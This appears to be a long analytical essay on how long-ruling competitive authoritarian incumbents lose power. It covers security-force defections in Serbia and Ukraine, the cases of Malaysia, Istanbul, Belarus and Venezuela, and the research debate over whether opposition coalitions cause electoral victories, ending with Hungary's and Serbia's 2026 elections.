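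The special forces were a bigger danger, because they were well paid and lived apart from the population. The most feared unit, the Red Berets, had only about 300 armed men. They could not have cleared Belgrade without shooting into the crowd, and they had little reason to expect the army or the ordinary police to support them afterwards. By several later accounts, Đinđić met their commander on the night of 4 October and got a promise that the unit would stay out. The essay in Hoover Digest suggests that men Milošević had used and then dropped may also have kept him misinformed, but its author calls this informed speculation.

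The army seems to have waited to see who would win. The opposition's leadership included a former chief of staff, General Momčilo Perišić, but it never got a promise that the army would not intervene. Marovic, a conscript that autumn, recalls that by the evening of 5 October every officer in his unit had disappeared, and the soldiers were debating whether to join the protest with or without their weapons. The officers came back in the morning and announced that there was a new government and that the army would stay out of politics. Koštunica met both Pavković and Milošević on 6 October, and Milošević conceded on television that night.

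### Kyiv's divided security services

Kuchma had less at stake than Milošević, since he was leaving office anyway. Binnendijk and Marovic report that Kuchma was personally unwilling to order a crackdown, though some of the businessmen around him had more to lose.

The Ukrainian opposition had begun seeking support in the army two years before the election. A retired air force chief, General Volodymyr Antonets, organised other retired officers to contact former colleagues and their families. They concentrated on the middle ranks, hoping the generals would realise that these officers would not carry out an order to shoot. Officers at that level eventually agreed informally not to use force against protesters. Similar talks with the police made no progress until the crowds appeared. Volodymyr Filenko, one of the organisers, said that no agreements would have been possible without so many people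 in the streets.

On the night of 28 November, a week into the protests, more than 10,000 Interior Ministry troops outside Kyiv received live ammunition and orders to move. Sympathisers in the special forces told the opposition, which contacted Western embassies within the hour. The army's chief of staff warned the ministry that he would place unarmed soldiers between its troops and the crowd. The head of the SBU, Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency, also made calls to get the troops withdrawn. The troops turned back before reaching the city.

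Nobody has established whether the troops would have opened fire that night, or even whether anyone meant to do more than frighten the protesters. The SBU's role is especially disputed. Its agents had raided activists' offices in October, and Yulia Tymoshenko, Yushchenko's main ally, thought its leaders had merely hedged their bets. Binnendijk did most of her interviews in the summer of 2005, when any officer had good reason to say he had supported the winning side. But hedging would have been enough to discourage an attack, because a commander is much less likely to attack if he thinks other armed units may oppose him, whatever their motives.

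Pop-Eleches and Robertson note in *Information, Elections, and Political Change* that important Ukrainian officials and judges changed sides in response to the protests, whereas Serbian officials began to defect after the opposition presented its own count. But Ukraine's Supreme Court acted only three days into the protests. On 25 November it barred the election commission from officially publishing the result, which prevented Yanukovych from taking office. On 3 December it annulled the run-off and, according to DW's *Court Orders New Ukrainian Election* (2004), ruled out any appeal.

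Kuchma had wanted a completely new election, in which his side could have run a less discredited candidate. CBS News' *Ukraine Court Calls For New Vote* reported that the court's 26 December deadline seemed to leave no time for one. The ruling still gave Yanukovych a chance to win. According to RFE/RL (2004), he called it unconstitutional but agreed the next day to take part in the vote it ordered. By then parliament had also voted to dismiss his government, so he had few better options.

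### Najib concedes and the king takes his time

In Malaysia, the opposition did not need force to remove Najib. Even with PAS's 18 seats, he would have been 15 short of a majority, and nearly all the other members of parliament belonged to parties that had just defeated him. Anwar Ibrahim, then in custody in a hospital, later said that Najib called him twice on election night and that he advised Najib to concede.

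Late the next morning Najib said that he accepted the people's verdict, but that no single party had a majority, so the king would have to decide whom to appoint. He had some grounds for this, because the authorities had never registered Pakatan Harapan as a coalition, and the constitution requires the king to choose the member of parliament who, in his judgement, is likely to have the support of most members. Mahathir had hoped to be sworn in that afternoon, but the king first met the leaders of the alliance's parties. By Wan Azizah's account, he offered her the job because she led the party whose symbol they had all used. She refused and kept to the agreement that Mahathir would be prime minister. He was sworn in shortly before ten that night, and the palace denied having delayed the appointment.

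Those hours gave Najib time to look for defectors from the winning side, but within days small parties were leaving his own coalition. Officials also had less reason than usual to fear a change of government, because Mahathir had run the country for 22 years and many senior civil servants and police officers had begun their careers under him.

### An annulment that made things worse

In Istanbul the incumbents did not accept their first defeat. İmamoğlu had been mayor for less than three weeks when the Supreme Election Council, a body of senior judges, annulled his victory on 6 May by seven votes to four, with its chairman dissenting. Voters had put their ballots for mayor, district mayor and city council into the same envelope, and the same officials had counted them, but the judges annulled only the mayoral result and kept the others, in which the AKP had done well.

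People across the city thus learned at the same moment that the ruling party had taken away an election it had lost. There were some protests, but Istanbul's voters didn't need to risk arrest because they could vote again. On 23 June Yıldırım conceded just over two hours after the polls closed, and Erdoğan congratulated İmamoğlu the same evening. İmamoğlu's lead was now so large that the electoral council could hardly blame it on irregularities, as it could with his tiny lead in the first vote.

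Erdoğan could also tolerate losing a city, especially as he still controlled its access to state money. But he did not feel bound to respect local elections in general. In August 2019 his government removed the newly elected HDP mayors of three large cities in the mainly Kurdish south-east, accusing them of links to terrorism. It probably accepted İmamoğlu's victory because he had just won clearly in the country's largest city, where overruling the voters a second time could have led to much more unrest.

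### Belarus and Venezuela, where the police and army held

In Belarus, huge protests failed to remove President Alexander Lukashenko. The authorities announced that he had won the election of 9 August 2020 with 80 per cent of the vote, against 10 per cent for Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who had stood after the police arrested her husband. Volunteers obtained tally sheets from about 1,300 of roughly 5,800 polling stations, and those sheets alone contained most of the votes she had officially received nationwide.

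Police arrested nearly 7,000 people in the first four days and beat many of them in custody, which made the protests grow. On 16 August perhaps 200,000 people marched in Minsk, a city of two million, and the next day workers at a tractor-truck factory shouted at Lukashenko to leave. Some policemen filmed themselves throwing away their uniforms, but no unit or senior commander changed sides. The strikes faded as managers threatened to fire people, and Russian staff replaced journalists who had walked out of state television. The police kept arresting people every weekend until the crowds shrank, and had arrested more than 30,000 by the end of the year.

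So the protesters solved the coordination problem, but the expected defections did not follow. Lukashenko had chosen his own security chiefs for 26 years, and the violence of the first few days gave many officers reason to fear prosecution if he lost power. On 27 August President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had formed a police reserve for use in Belarus if necessary. Officers could now be fairly sure that Lukashenko would stay in power. Belarus was also hardly a competitive authoritarian regime any more, since the authorities had kept the best-known challengers off the ballot and the official result bore almost no relation to the votes.

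Venezuela's opposition had far better proof. Voting machines there print a tally sheet at each polling station, and party witnesses have a right to a copy. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the opposition published the sheets from more than 80 per cent of the machines. They showed about 7.3 million votes for its candidate, Edmundo González, and 3.3 million for President Nicolás Maduro. The election commission declared Maduro the winner and credited González with 5.3 million votes nationwide, two million fewer than he had on the published sheets alone. It never released results by polling station. Maduro was four million votes behind on the published sheets, and the missing ones could not have closed that gap because they would have covered only about two million votes.

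People protested the next day, even in poor districts of Caracas that had long supported the government. About two dozen died, and police arrested some 2,000. The defence minister declared the armed forces loyal to Maduro, the supreme court confirmed his victory in August, and González fled to Spain in September. Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

The officers had a lot to lose by changing sides. Generals ran much of the trade in oil, minerals and imported food, and military counterintelligence had jailed many of their colleagues on suspicion of plotting. Several senior figures, including the defence minister, also faced criminal charges in the United States. The opposition offered guarantees to defectors, but could hardly protect them from an American court.

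American forces eventually removed Maduro, seizing him in Caracas in January 2026 and taking him to New York for trial. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, not González. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) call it an open question whether Venezuela will become a democracy again as a result. Of the 27 cases they studied since 1999 in which elected leaders eroded democracy, only Nicaragua and Venezuela had become consolidated authoritarian systems. Most of the other leaders left office, usually because they lost an election or reached a term limit. That is encouraging, but many of those leaders governed countries much more democratic than Serbia under Milošević.

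### How much did courts and foreign governments matter?

Courts more often followed the balance of power than changed it. Yugoslavia's constitutional court annulled at least part of the election just before the Belgrade protest, which made the crowd angrier, then declared Koštunica the winner the day after protesters took parliament. Venezuela's supreme court sided with the incumbent, who had the army's support. Only Ukraine's court seems to have affected the outcome much. It ruled while the security services were divided and nobody knew who would win, and its ruling gave both sides an orderly way to settle the dispute. Even so, the judges might have ruled differently without the protests outside.

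Foreign governments also had more influence where the ruler's own side was already wavering. A Western diplomat who telephoned Kyiv on the night of 28 November at first thought that the embassies had stopped the troops. The next morning he learned of the call from the army's chief of staff and decided that it had mattered more. *Ukraine Imports Democracy* (McFaul 2007) finds that foreign aid helped cause the Orange Revolution by strengthening independent media and exposing fraud, but that such efforts fail where local people don't want change. Russia openly supported Yanukovych but could not save him. Its help for Lukashenko worked better, probably because his security forces had not split. American sanctions and rewards for Maduro's arrest did not split Venezuela's security forces.

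### Did the rulers expect to be safe?

A ruler who expects to go to prison has a strong reason to hold on to power, so one might expect only those with little to fear to concede. Mečiar had his amnesty, Kuchma could count on the constitutional changes to weaken his successor's powers, and Erdoğan was not leaving office.

Milošević and Najib don't fit this pattern. The war crimes tribunal in The Hague had indicted Milošević in 1999, and in October 2000 Greek and Cypriot officials said they would arrest him if he came. Russia's foreign minister, who met him on the day he conceded, denied they had discussed any guarantees. Milošević did have some grounds for hope, since Koštunica opposed sending him to The Hague, and Milošević announced he would lead his party in opposition. The new authorities arrested him within six months. Najib tried to fly to Indonesia two days after Mahathir's swearing-in,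 but the new government stopped him. He later went to prison over the missing billions.

Both men may have misjudged their prospects, but by the time they conceded they also had very few people left who would act for them. The expectations of the people who carry out a ruler's orders probably matter more than the ruler's own. A Serbian police commander could let the crowd through and keep his job under Koštunica, and many did roughly that. A Venezuelan general with a share of the oil trade and an American indictment could not expect to keep his job under a new government, and the opposition could not change that by publishing tally sheets.

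## Do coalitions cause victories, or do they form when rulers are already weak?

In all five contests, opposition parties cooperated in some way and the opposition won. But cooperation may not be the reason, because parties may unite only once they see that the ruler is in trouble. Malaysia's opposition parties divided districts among themselves on and off from 1990 and lost six general elections before they won one. To find out how much coalitions contribute, researchers have compared many elections with and without a united opposition.

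### Do united oppositions win more often?

In the most influential of these comparisons, *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, Howard and Roessler (2006) examined roughly 50 elections between 1990 and 2002 to find out why a minority of them made the regime considerably less authoritarian. They compared the elections statistically, studied Kenya in detail, and concluded that the most important factor was whether opposition leaders had formed a coalition that could credibly challenge the ruler. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, similarly found that over the past decade, broad coalitions had beaten leaders who were undermining democracy considerably more often than divided oppositions had.

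Kenya illustrates why it is attractive to conclude that coalitions cause victories, and why that is hard to prove. President Daniel arap Moi won the 1992 election with about 36 per cent of the vote and the 1997 election with about 40, because several opposition candidates split the rest. In 2002 the main opposition parties united behind Mwai Kibaki, who got about 62 per cent against 31 for the ruling party's candidate. If two opposition candidates had split Kibaki's votes evenly, all three would have roughly tied, so the coalition mattered.

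But Moi had also reached his term limit by 2002. He chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor, and this drove several senior figures, including Raila Odinga, out of the ruling party. The defectors then formed half of Kibaki's coalition. So the coalition beat the ruling party, but it took that form only because the ruling party was already breaking up.

Suppose, as an invented example, that whether or not the opposition unites, strong rulers lose 10 per cent of elections and weak rulers lose 50 per cent. In 100 elections against each kind of ruler, opposition parties unite against 20 of the strong rulers and 60 of the weak ones. The united oppositions win 32 of their 80 elections (2 against strong rulers and 30 against weak ones), or 40 per cent. The divided oppositions win 28 of 120, or 23 per cent. Coalitions have no effect in this example, but they appear to almost double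 the chance of victory because they form more often against weak rulers.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing elections in which the rulers seem about equally weak. But party leaders know things that no dataset records, such as private poll results or which ministers are thinking of changing sides.

Wahman, who had already found that parties are more likely to unite when conditions favour a victory, tested Howard and Roessler's claim on a much larger sample. Wahman (2012), in *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, used 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004. United oppositions did win more often. But the improvement in democracy was short-lived, and it was closely tied to the cases in which the opposition had won. Part of it probably wasn't real either. Researchers usually measure democracy with ratings, and Wahman points out that a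 country's ratings tend to rise when its government changes hands, even if the new government behaves much like the old one. (Whether the new governments did behave better is a separate question.)

He also found that coalitions were more common where the government was weak and the opposition thought it could win, which is the problem the invented example illustrates. The true effect of uniting is therefore probably smaller than the difference in success rates, but we can't tell from his study how much smaller. The sample also covers authoritarian elections of every kind, including many that the opposition had almost no chance of winning.

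*Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes* (Donno 2013) includes the ruler's strength in its explanation. It separates competitive regimes from hegemonic ones, whose rulers dominate elections so thoroughly that they face little real competition. The study covers 1990 to 2007 and considers pressure from opposition coalitions and from foreign governments that attach democratic conditions to aid or other benefits. Both mattered where incumbents were weaker. On this account, weakness makes a ruler beatable, but defeat still requires pressure from the opposition or from abroad.

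That fits Kenya well, where Moi won two elections in which most voters chose other candidates. But the two categories are broad. Some competitive authoritarian rulers are much weaker than others, and opposition parties may still have united mainly against the weakest.

### Campaign techniques or weak regimes?

Coalitions were not enough to defeat the rulers of Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus. Bunce and Wolchik spent six years studying eleven elections in nine postcommunist countries and conducted more than 200 interviews. The incumbents or their candidates lost in Slovakia in 1998, Croatia and Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. They held on in Armenia in 2003 and 2008, Azerbaijan in 2003 and 2005, and Belarus in 2006. In these three countries, too, the opposition had formed coalitions and large crowds had protested against rigged results.

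According to Bunce and Wolchik, unity was only one of the campaign techniques that winning oppositions used. These oppositions also registered new voters and persuaded people to vote, campaigned energetically across the country, and placed observers in polling stations. Many of these techniques spread from country to country. Activists who had won in Slovakia helped the Serbian opposition, and Serbs later trained Georgians and Ukrainians, often with American money.

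Bunce and Wolchik also compared these elections with earlier ones in the same countries. Except in Slovakia, the opposition had always lost before, often in circumstances that looked similar. They reasoned that if the ruler and the institutions had hardly changed, the opposition's behaviour was a more likely explanation for the different result.

Lucan Way, Levitsky's co-author, thought the techniques were getting credit for defeating rulers who were already failing. In *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*, Way (2008) points out that several of the "colour revolutions" (the electoral revolutions in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan) were not very surprising. Georgia's ruling party had largely disintegrated by 2002, a year before the president fell. The oppositions may have used similar methods because elections and protests were the obvious way to remove such rulers, not because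 they were copying one another.

Way's best evidence is Belarus in 2006. The main opposition leaders there agreed on a single candidate, Aliaksandr Milinkevich, and Serbian activists helped train their youth movement, Zubr. The opposition used humour, avoided violence, chose a colour and put up tents after the rigged vote, as the Ukrainians had done. Way argues that it followed the model more faithfully than Kyrgyzstan's opposition had a year earlier, yet President Lukashenko was never in danger. In Armenia the opposition modelled its protests on Georgia's and failed twice.

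The size of the protests doesn't predict the outcome well either. Georgia's president resigned as tens of thousands of people protested, and Kyrgyzstan's president left during a rally of about ten thousand, but Armenia's government survived protests by 100,000 to 200,000 people in 1996.

Way's alternative comes from *Competitive Authoritarianism*, where he and Levitsky argue that the fate of such regimes depends mainly on linkage and the incumbent's organisational power. Linkage is the density of a country's economic, political and social ties with the United States and Western Europe. Organisational power is the strength of the ruling party and the state. Way considers a ruler relatively safe if he has a single well-established ruling party, security forces that have won a major violent conflict, or control over the economy through state ownership or mineral wealth.

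Authoritarian behaviour is riskier for rulers in countries with strong ties to the West. A government that rigs an election may lose its chance of joining the EU, and voters and businesses will blame it for that. Way found in 2008 that no authoritarian regime in Central and South-Eastern Europe had survived the post-Cold War period, while close to half of the undemocratic governments in the former Soviet Union, or their chosen successors, had lasted since 1992. Where ties are weak, the outcome depends more on whether the ruler's organisation holds together.

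Hungary has since weakened the argument about ties. Viktor Orbán spent years tilting elections in a country already in the EU, and stayed in office for sixteen years. The prospect of membership may restrain a government much more than membership itself, because the EU can keep a country out more easily than it can punish a member.

Bunce and Wolchik replied to Way in *Debating the Color Revolutions* (2009). They accepted that some regimes are more vulnerable than others, but objected that he had ignored how long even very weak regimes can last. They also argued that many voters would have stayed home or supported the government without the new campaign methods.

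Each side argues best against an extreme version of the other's view. It is hard to explain the failure in Belarus if good techniques are enough to win, or Moi's victories in Kenya if weak rulers simply fall. The most useful comparison would be between weak rulers who faced a united opposition and equally weak rulers who faced a divided one, but the eleven elections offer few examples because most of the oppositions had united.

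### Testing both explanations on the five elections

Slovakia fits the argument about Western ties best. Way thinks the prospect of joining the EU helps explain why Mečiar never tried to steal an election outright. That prospect also gave his opponents a strong argument, since only they could credibly promise membership.

The party mergers may have mattered less in Slovakia than they seem to. The three smallest parties in the SDK had 7.6 per cent between them in a March 1998 poll. If they had run alone and missed the 5 per cent threshold, the SDK's 26.3 per cent would have fallen to about 19. If the Hungarian parties, which won 9.1 per cent together, had also missed it, the remaining opposition parties would still have had about 41 per cent of the vote, against 36 per cent for Mečiar's party and the Slovak National Party together. That would have given the opposition roughly 80 of the 150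 seats, a small majority. This assumes that everyone would have voted the same way, and a divided opposition might well have discouraged voters. But Mečiar's main problem was that he had too few votes and no willing partners.

Milošević faced an opposition coalition in Serbia both in the winter of 1996–97 and in 2000. In the first crisis, he survived three months of mass protest. By 2000 he had fought another war, NATO's bombing and foreign sanctions had left him with less money for salaries and favours, and officials in the security services were thinking about their future without him. Way reports that he called the election early because he feared the damaged electricity grid would fail during the winter.

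All this supports Way's view that the crisis turned more people against Milošević than Otpor did. He also points out that the Serbian revolution was less peaceful than its organisers' training suggests. Police and army veterans had formed armed groups to seize government buildings, and Zoran Đinđić said afterwards that an opposition must show it is ready to fight back if the security forces attack it.

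But the opposition had also changed since 1996. It now had a candidate with a clean reputation, a youth movement and an independent count of most of the vote. An economic crisis can turn voters against a ruler, but it doesn't explain how the opposition could count the votes independently. Since both the regime and the opposition's methods changed between the two crises, we can't tell from Serbia which change was decisive.

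In Ukraine the ruler's weakness clearly came first. President Kuchma's approval rating was in single figures by 2002, and Yushchenko's bloc won more votes than any other party in that year's parliamentary election. Tymoshenko agreed to support Yushchenko two years later, when he was already the favourite. Foreign help seems to have been less important than many people assume. Way cites an estimate that it made up only 2 per cent of the resources of the youth movement Pora. Most of the opposition's campaign money came from Ukrainian businesses and other domestic sources, and Yushchenko had been Kuchma's prime minister. A ruler with a firmer hold on the economy and on his own allies might have prevented both the funding and the defection. Still, an unpopular government almost kept the presidency by fraud, and observers and protesters were needed to stop it.

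Malaysia is the hardest case for Way's theory because the regime had every strength that Way lists and still lost. UMNO was a large, well-established party, the state had defeated a communist insurgency, and the government controlled a rich national oil company. Way's theory is supposed to identify vulnerable regimes in advance, so it doesn't help to argue after the defeat that UMNO must have been weaker than it looked because a former leader could leave and take voters with him. The theory better explains why the ruling coalition lasted 61 years.

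Opposition unity also explains only part of the Malaysian result, since a broader alliance had lost in 2013, before the corruption scandal and the split in the ruling party. The 2018 alliance gave the defectors a coalition to join and kept its members from competing against each other in more than 200 districts. It could not have caused the split, but without the alliance the defectors might have formed just another small party.

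The arithmetic is clearest in Istanbul, where the HDP's 2018 vote was larger than İmamoğlu's winning margin, even in the rerun. But the AKP was also in trouble for other reasons, as inflation was close to 20 per cent in March 2019 and the economy was in recession. The party lost Ankara on the same day as the first Istanbul vote. The AKP was still strong enough nationally to keep the presidency, as Levitsky and Way's theory would suggest.

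In Ukraine, Malaysia and Istanbul, the ruler was losing support before the opposition reached its final agreement. In Malaysia and Istanbul, that agreement probably decided whether he would lose.

### The danger of nearly winning

A coalition can strengthen an opposition but leave it worse off if it comes close to winning and loses. *When you come at the king* (Samet 2024) calls such a result a "nearly stunning election". The ruler has learned that he might lose next time, and he can still use the police and the courts to prevent it.

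Oren Samet, a political scientist at Berkeley, examined every election between 1990 and 2022 in which the same authoritarian leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that there were 286 such elections. Opposition coalitions competed in 58 of them, and 28 of the 286 ended in turnover. The median vote share was 36 per cent for coalitions and 13 per cent for single opposition parties.

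Part of that gap comes from adding the parties' votes together. Two parties with 13 per cent each would have 26 per cent if they merged, even if the merger attracted no new voters. The rest could arise because unity appeals to voters or because parties unite against weaker rulers.

Samet then looked at what happened after elections that the ruler survived. When the opposition had done moderately well, democracy tended to improve a little, perhaps because the ruler made concessions. When the opposition's share was close to 50 per cent, democracy declined sharply, and the effect lasted at least several years. The evidence was weaker when Samet looked separately at repression and electoral fraud. CDDRL suggests that rulers have other options, such as keeping the opposition off state media or reducing the number of seats parties can contest.

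Cambodia is his main case. Prime Minister Hun Sen had been in power since 1985, and in the 2008 election the largest opposition party won only 22 per cent of the vote. The two main opposition parties merged before the 2013 election. Hun Sen was so confident that he pardoned one of their leaders, Sam Rainsy, and let him return from exile. The merged party won about 45 per cent, much more than the two parties had won separately in 2008. It alleged fraud, refused to take its seats and organised protests. The authorities used violence against the protesters, but Hun Sen also agreed to reform the election commission.

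The concessions didn't last. In 2015 members of Hun Sen's bodyguard beat opposition lawmakers in public, and he withdrew Rainsy's pardon. His government then hired a foreign polling firm, which found that the opposition had become even more popular. After the opposition did well again in the 2017 local elections, the authorities arrested its leader, Kem Sokha, and the supreme court dissolved the party. Hun Sen's party won every seat in parliament in 2018.

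Near wins by the opposition may look more dangerous in the data than they are. Samet has to leave out elections that ended in turnover, because he is asking what surviving rulers do next. For example, if the opponents of 20 rulers each win about half the vote, ten rulers might accept the result and leave office while the other ten stay by cheating or making threats. Only the second ten remain in the comparison, and they would probably have become more repressive anyway. An easy victory doesn't test whether a ruler would accept defeat, so the rulers who win easily include both those who would and those who wouldn't.

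Official vote shares can also hide a stolen election. In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition won about 43 per cent of the vote in the official count, which looks like a near win, but about two-thirds according to the tally sheets the opposition published.

The Cambodian case is useful because it follows one ruler over time. Hun Sen was willing to pardon an opponent he thought was weak, but he banned that opponent's party when it became a threat. Samet sees similar patterns in Zimbabwe and Venezuela. In Zimbabwe, President Robert Mugabe officially came second in the first round of the 2008 election. His opponent then withdrew from the run-off because of violence by Mugabe's supporters and security forces.

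In Malaysia, by contrast, the opposition was able to run again after nearly winning. It won most of the votes in 2013 but lost the election. Najib's government then charged critics with sedition, and Anwar Ibrahim went back to prison. But the government did not ban the main opposition parties, and they won in 2018. A near win can therefore lead to repression without ending the opposition's chance of winning a later election.

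Samet doesn't conclude that oppositions should stay divided. Uniting is a gamble, because it can raise the chance of a near win as well as the chance of victory. Suppose it raises an opposition's chance of winning from 5 to 20 per cent, and its chance of a near win from 10 to 40 per cent. The chance of victory rises by 15 percentage points and the chance of a near win by 30, so uniting is worthwhile only if a victory would do more than twice as much good as the crackdown after a near win would do harm. Party leaders can't know these numbers in advance, and they can hardly aim for only 30 per cent of the vote to avoid a crackdown. But an opposition that expects to get close has good reason to prepare before election day for what the ruler may do if he stays in power.

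### How often do these rulers lose?

Estimates of how often these rulers lose elections range from about one in ten to much higher, depending on which rulers researchers count. Samet found 28 turnovers in 286 elections, or about 10 per cent. His sample includes only rulers or parties that had been in power for at least ten years, so it excludes those who lost sooner. It also includes elections in which the opposition never had a realistic chance.

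In *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, Hern and Jacob identify 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which a government that was making its country less democratic sought re-election. These governments lost 30 of the elections, including 41 per cent of those in countries that were still democracies (22 of 54) but only 16 per cent of those in autocracies (8 of 51). The figure for autocracies is imprecise because there are so few cases. If the 51 elections are treated as a random sample, 8 defeats are compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 28 per cent.

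This is probably the closest available figure to a rate for competitive authoritarian regimes. But some of the autocracies in the sample may have been too closed for anyone to defeat the ruler, which would lower the rate. The sample also leaves out regimes that were unfair but no longer getting worse.

Hern and Jacob also found that incumbents were more likely to lose after using highly visible repression, such as jailing opposition leaders or closing media outlets. Subtler methods, such as packing a court, were less likely to provoke voters. The link between visible repression and defeat was strongest in democracies, where people could find out what the government had done and their votes against it counted.

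More encouraging figures come from Corrales and Stokes. In 20 of the 27 episodes of backsliding in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, which cover 22 countries, the leader left office without having established full authoritarian rule. Six leaders lost when they stood for re-election, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia, and another six left because of term limits. Turnout rose in all six elections that the leaders lost, so Corrales and Stokes advise oppositions to invest in getting people to vote, even under unfair rules. (Higher turnout may partly be a sign of how angry voters already were.)

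These figures cover a much broader group than competitive authoritarian regimes. They include countries that were democracies when an elected leader started to erode them. Many of these leaders made only limited progress. When voters removed the governments of the United States, Brazil and Poland, the courts and election authorities were still independent enough to confirm the result. Malaysia before 2018 would not qualify because it had no established democracy to erode, and Corrales and Stokes exclude Russia for a similar reason.

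Corrales and Stokes also count leaders, whereas Hern and Jacob count elections. Orbán appears in Corrales and Stokes's figures as one leader who lost. But he won re-election in 2014, 2018 and 2022 before losing in 2026, so counting elections gives a defeat rate of one in four. When a leader wins several elections before losing, counting leaders makes voters look more powerful than counting elections does. The leaders in Corrales and Stokes's study stayed in office for nine years on average, long enough to do considerable damage.

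Allowing competition doesn't seem to make an authoritarian regime fall sooner. In *Portents of Pluralism*, Brownlee compared 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004 and found that competitive authoritarian ones were not especially likely to lose power. But when they did lose power, a democracy was more likely to replace them.

The risk also seems to change over time. *Institutionalising electoral uncertainty and authoritarian regime survival* (Bernhard, Edgell and Lindberg, 2019) covers 262 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010. Where elections were competitive, the first three substantially increased the chance of a transition to democracy, and the danger to the ruler declined after the third. This may be because rulers learn how to win and opponents lose hope, or because the weakest rulers have already lost power. Malaysia's ruling coalition, however, had won all 13 previous general elections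 when it lost in 2018.

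## Can one new movement win where party coalitions lost?

In Hungary and Serbia, a coalition of opposition parties lost to a long-serving incumbent, and a single new movement beat him a few years later. Six Hungarian parties ran together in 2022 and lost heavily to Fidesz, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party. In 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a party hardly anyone had heard of three years earlier. Serbia's main opposition coalition lost to President Aleksandar Vučić's party in December 2023. In October 2026 Vučić lost to the Student List, which had grown out of two years of protests. Turkey's opposition also built a very broad alliance for the 2023 presidential election and lost narrowly.

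| Election | Main challenger | Challenger's vote | Incumbent's vote | Seats, challenger to incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, April 2022 | Alliance of six parties | 34.4% | 54.1% | 57 to 135, of 199 |
| Turkey, presidential run-off, May 2023 | Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, backed by six parties | 47.8% | 52.2% | – |
| Serbia, December 2023 | Serbia Against Violence, a coalition | About 24% | About 47% | 65 to 129, of 250 |
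| Hungary, April 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 38.6% | 141 to 52, of 199 |
| Serbia, October 2026 | Student List | About 52% | About 40% | 135–140 to about 105, of 250 (Vučić's estimate) |

The 2026 figures for Hungary are the election office's final ones, as given in the Council of Europe observers' report, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán 2026). Early accounts such as OSW's *Elections in Hungary* gave Tisza 138 seats, but it overtook Fidesz in three constituencies after officials counted the ballots of people voting abroad or away from home.

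### Why the coalitions lost

In all three defeats, more than half of the voters chose the incumbent's side. Fidesz won 54 per cent, Erdoğan won 52, and Vučić's party and its Socialist partners together won about 53. Uniting all the votes against the ruler would therefore not have been enough.

Hungary's opposition parties still had good reason to unite. More than half of the seats in parliament come from single-member constituencies, and Fidesz had been winning most of these against a divided opposition. Joint opposition candidates had won in Budapest and other cities in 2019. For 2022, the six parties agreed on one candidate per constituency, a joint list, and a primary to choose their candidate for prime minister.

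*Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone* (Şar and Musil, 2026) describes how the primary went badly. After the first round, the mayors in second and third place agreed that one of them should withdraw to help the other beat Klára Dobrev of the Democratic Coalition (DK). They argued about who should withdraw until a few days before the run-off. The third-placed mayor, Péter Márki-Zay, became the nominee. Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the election, and Márki-Zay suggested that Hungary could send military support. The remark helped Orbán, who was promising to keep the country out of the war.

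The six parties had won about 46 per cent of the vote in 2018, when they mostly ran separately, but won only 34 per cent together. Şar and Musil argue that Jobbik's right-wing, rural voters disliked its alliance with the left-liberal DK and moved to Our Homeland, a far-right party founded by former Jobbik members. Our Homeland won 6 per cent, which accounts for at most about half of the loss. Fidesz also gained about 5 points, probably in part from former Jobbik voters.

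In Turkey the alliance argued over its candidate. Kılıçdaroğlu led the CHP, the largest of the six parties. The leader of the nationalist İYİ Party doubted that he could win and wanted either Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, or Mansur Yavaş, the mayor of Ankara. Her party walked out two months before the vote and returned three days later. İmamoğlu would have been a risky choice because a court had convicted him in December 2022 of insulting election officials, and a higher court could have barred him from politics by upholding the verdict.

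The pro-Kurdish party supported Kılıçdaroğlu, as it had supported İmamoğlu in 2019, and Erdoğan accused him of working with terrorists. According to Şar and Musil, many nationalists left for an ultranationalist protest party. The nationalist Sinan Oğan took about 5 per cent in the first round and then endorsed Erdoğan. The CHP had also given small conservative parties places on its parliamentary list. Secular voters hesitated to support those candidates, and conservatives to vote for a CHP list. *How to Lose an Election to Far-Right Populists*, which draws on interviews with 16 activists and voters, calls this kind of arrangement an "abacus alliance" because it relies on adding up the parties' votes.

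A swing of just over two points would have changed the result of the run-off. Any of these problems, or Erdoğan's hold over television, could therefore have caused Kılıçdaroğlu's defeat.

Serbia's coalition was much further behind, trailing Vučić's party by more than 20 points nationally. It was named Serbia Against Violence after the protests that followed two mass shootings in May 2023. Several other opposition lists ran separately. Belgrade's city election was fairly close, though, and domestic observers reported that people from elsewhere had registered to vote there.

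### How Tisza became the only challenger

Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader, came from inside Orbán's system. He had once been married to the justice minister and had run a state-owned company. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that the president, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man convicted of covering up sexual abuse at a children's home. Magyar then broke publicly with Fidesz, attacked its corruption and took over Tisza, which was a tiny party at the time.

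Four months later Tisza won 30 per cent in the European Parliament election, while a joint list of DK and two other left-wing parties won only 8 per cent. Seats in that election are proportional to votes, so people could vote for a new party without helping Fidesz win a constituency. The result showed everyone who wanted Orbán out which opposition party was strongest, and did so better than the negotiations and primary that opposition leaders had tried earlier.

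Magyar refused to ally with the older parties. He called DK the "blue Fidesz" and treated the established opposition as part of the system. Most of those parties then stood aside. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the OSCE's election office, names the Greens, Momentum, the Socialists and Dialogue as parties that put forward no national list. Only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990. DK ran one but fell below the 5 per cent threshold. Together, DK, a satirical party and the lists of national minorities won about 2.6 per cent of the vote.

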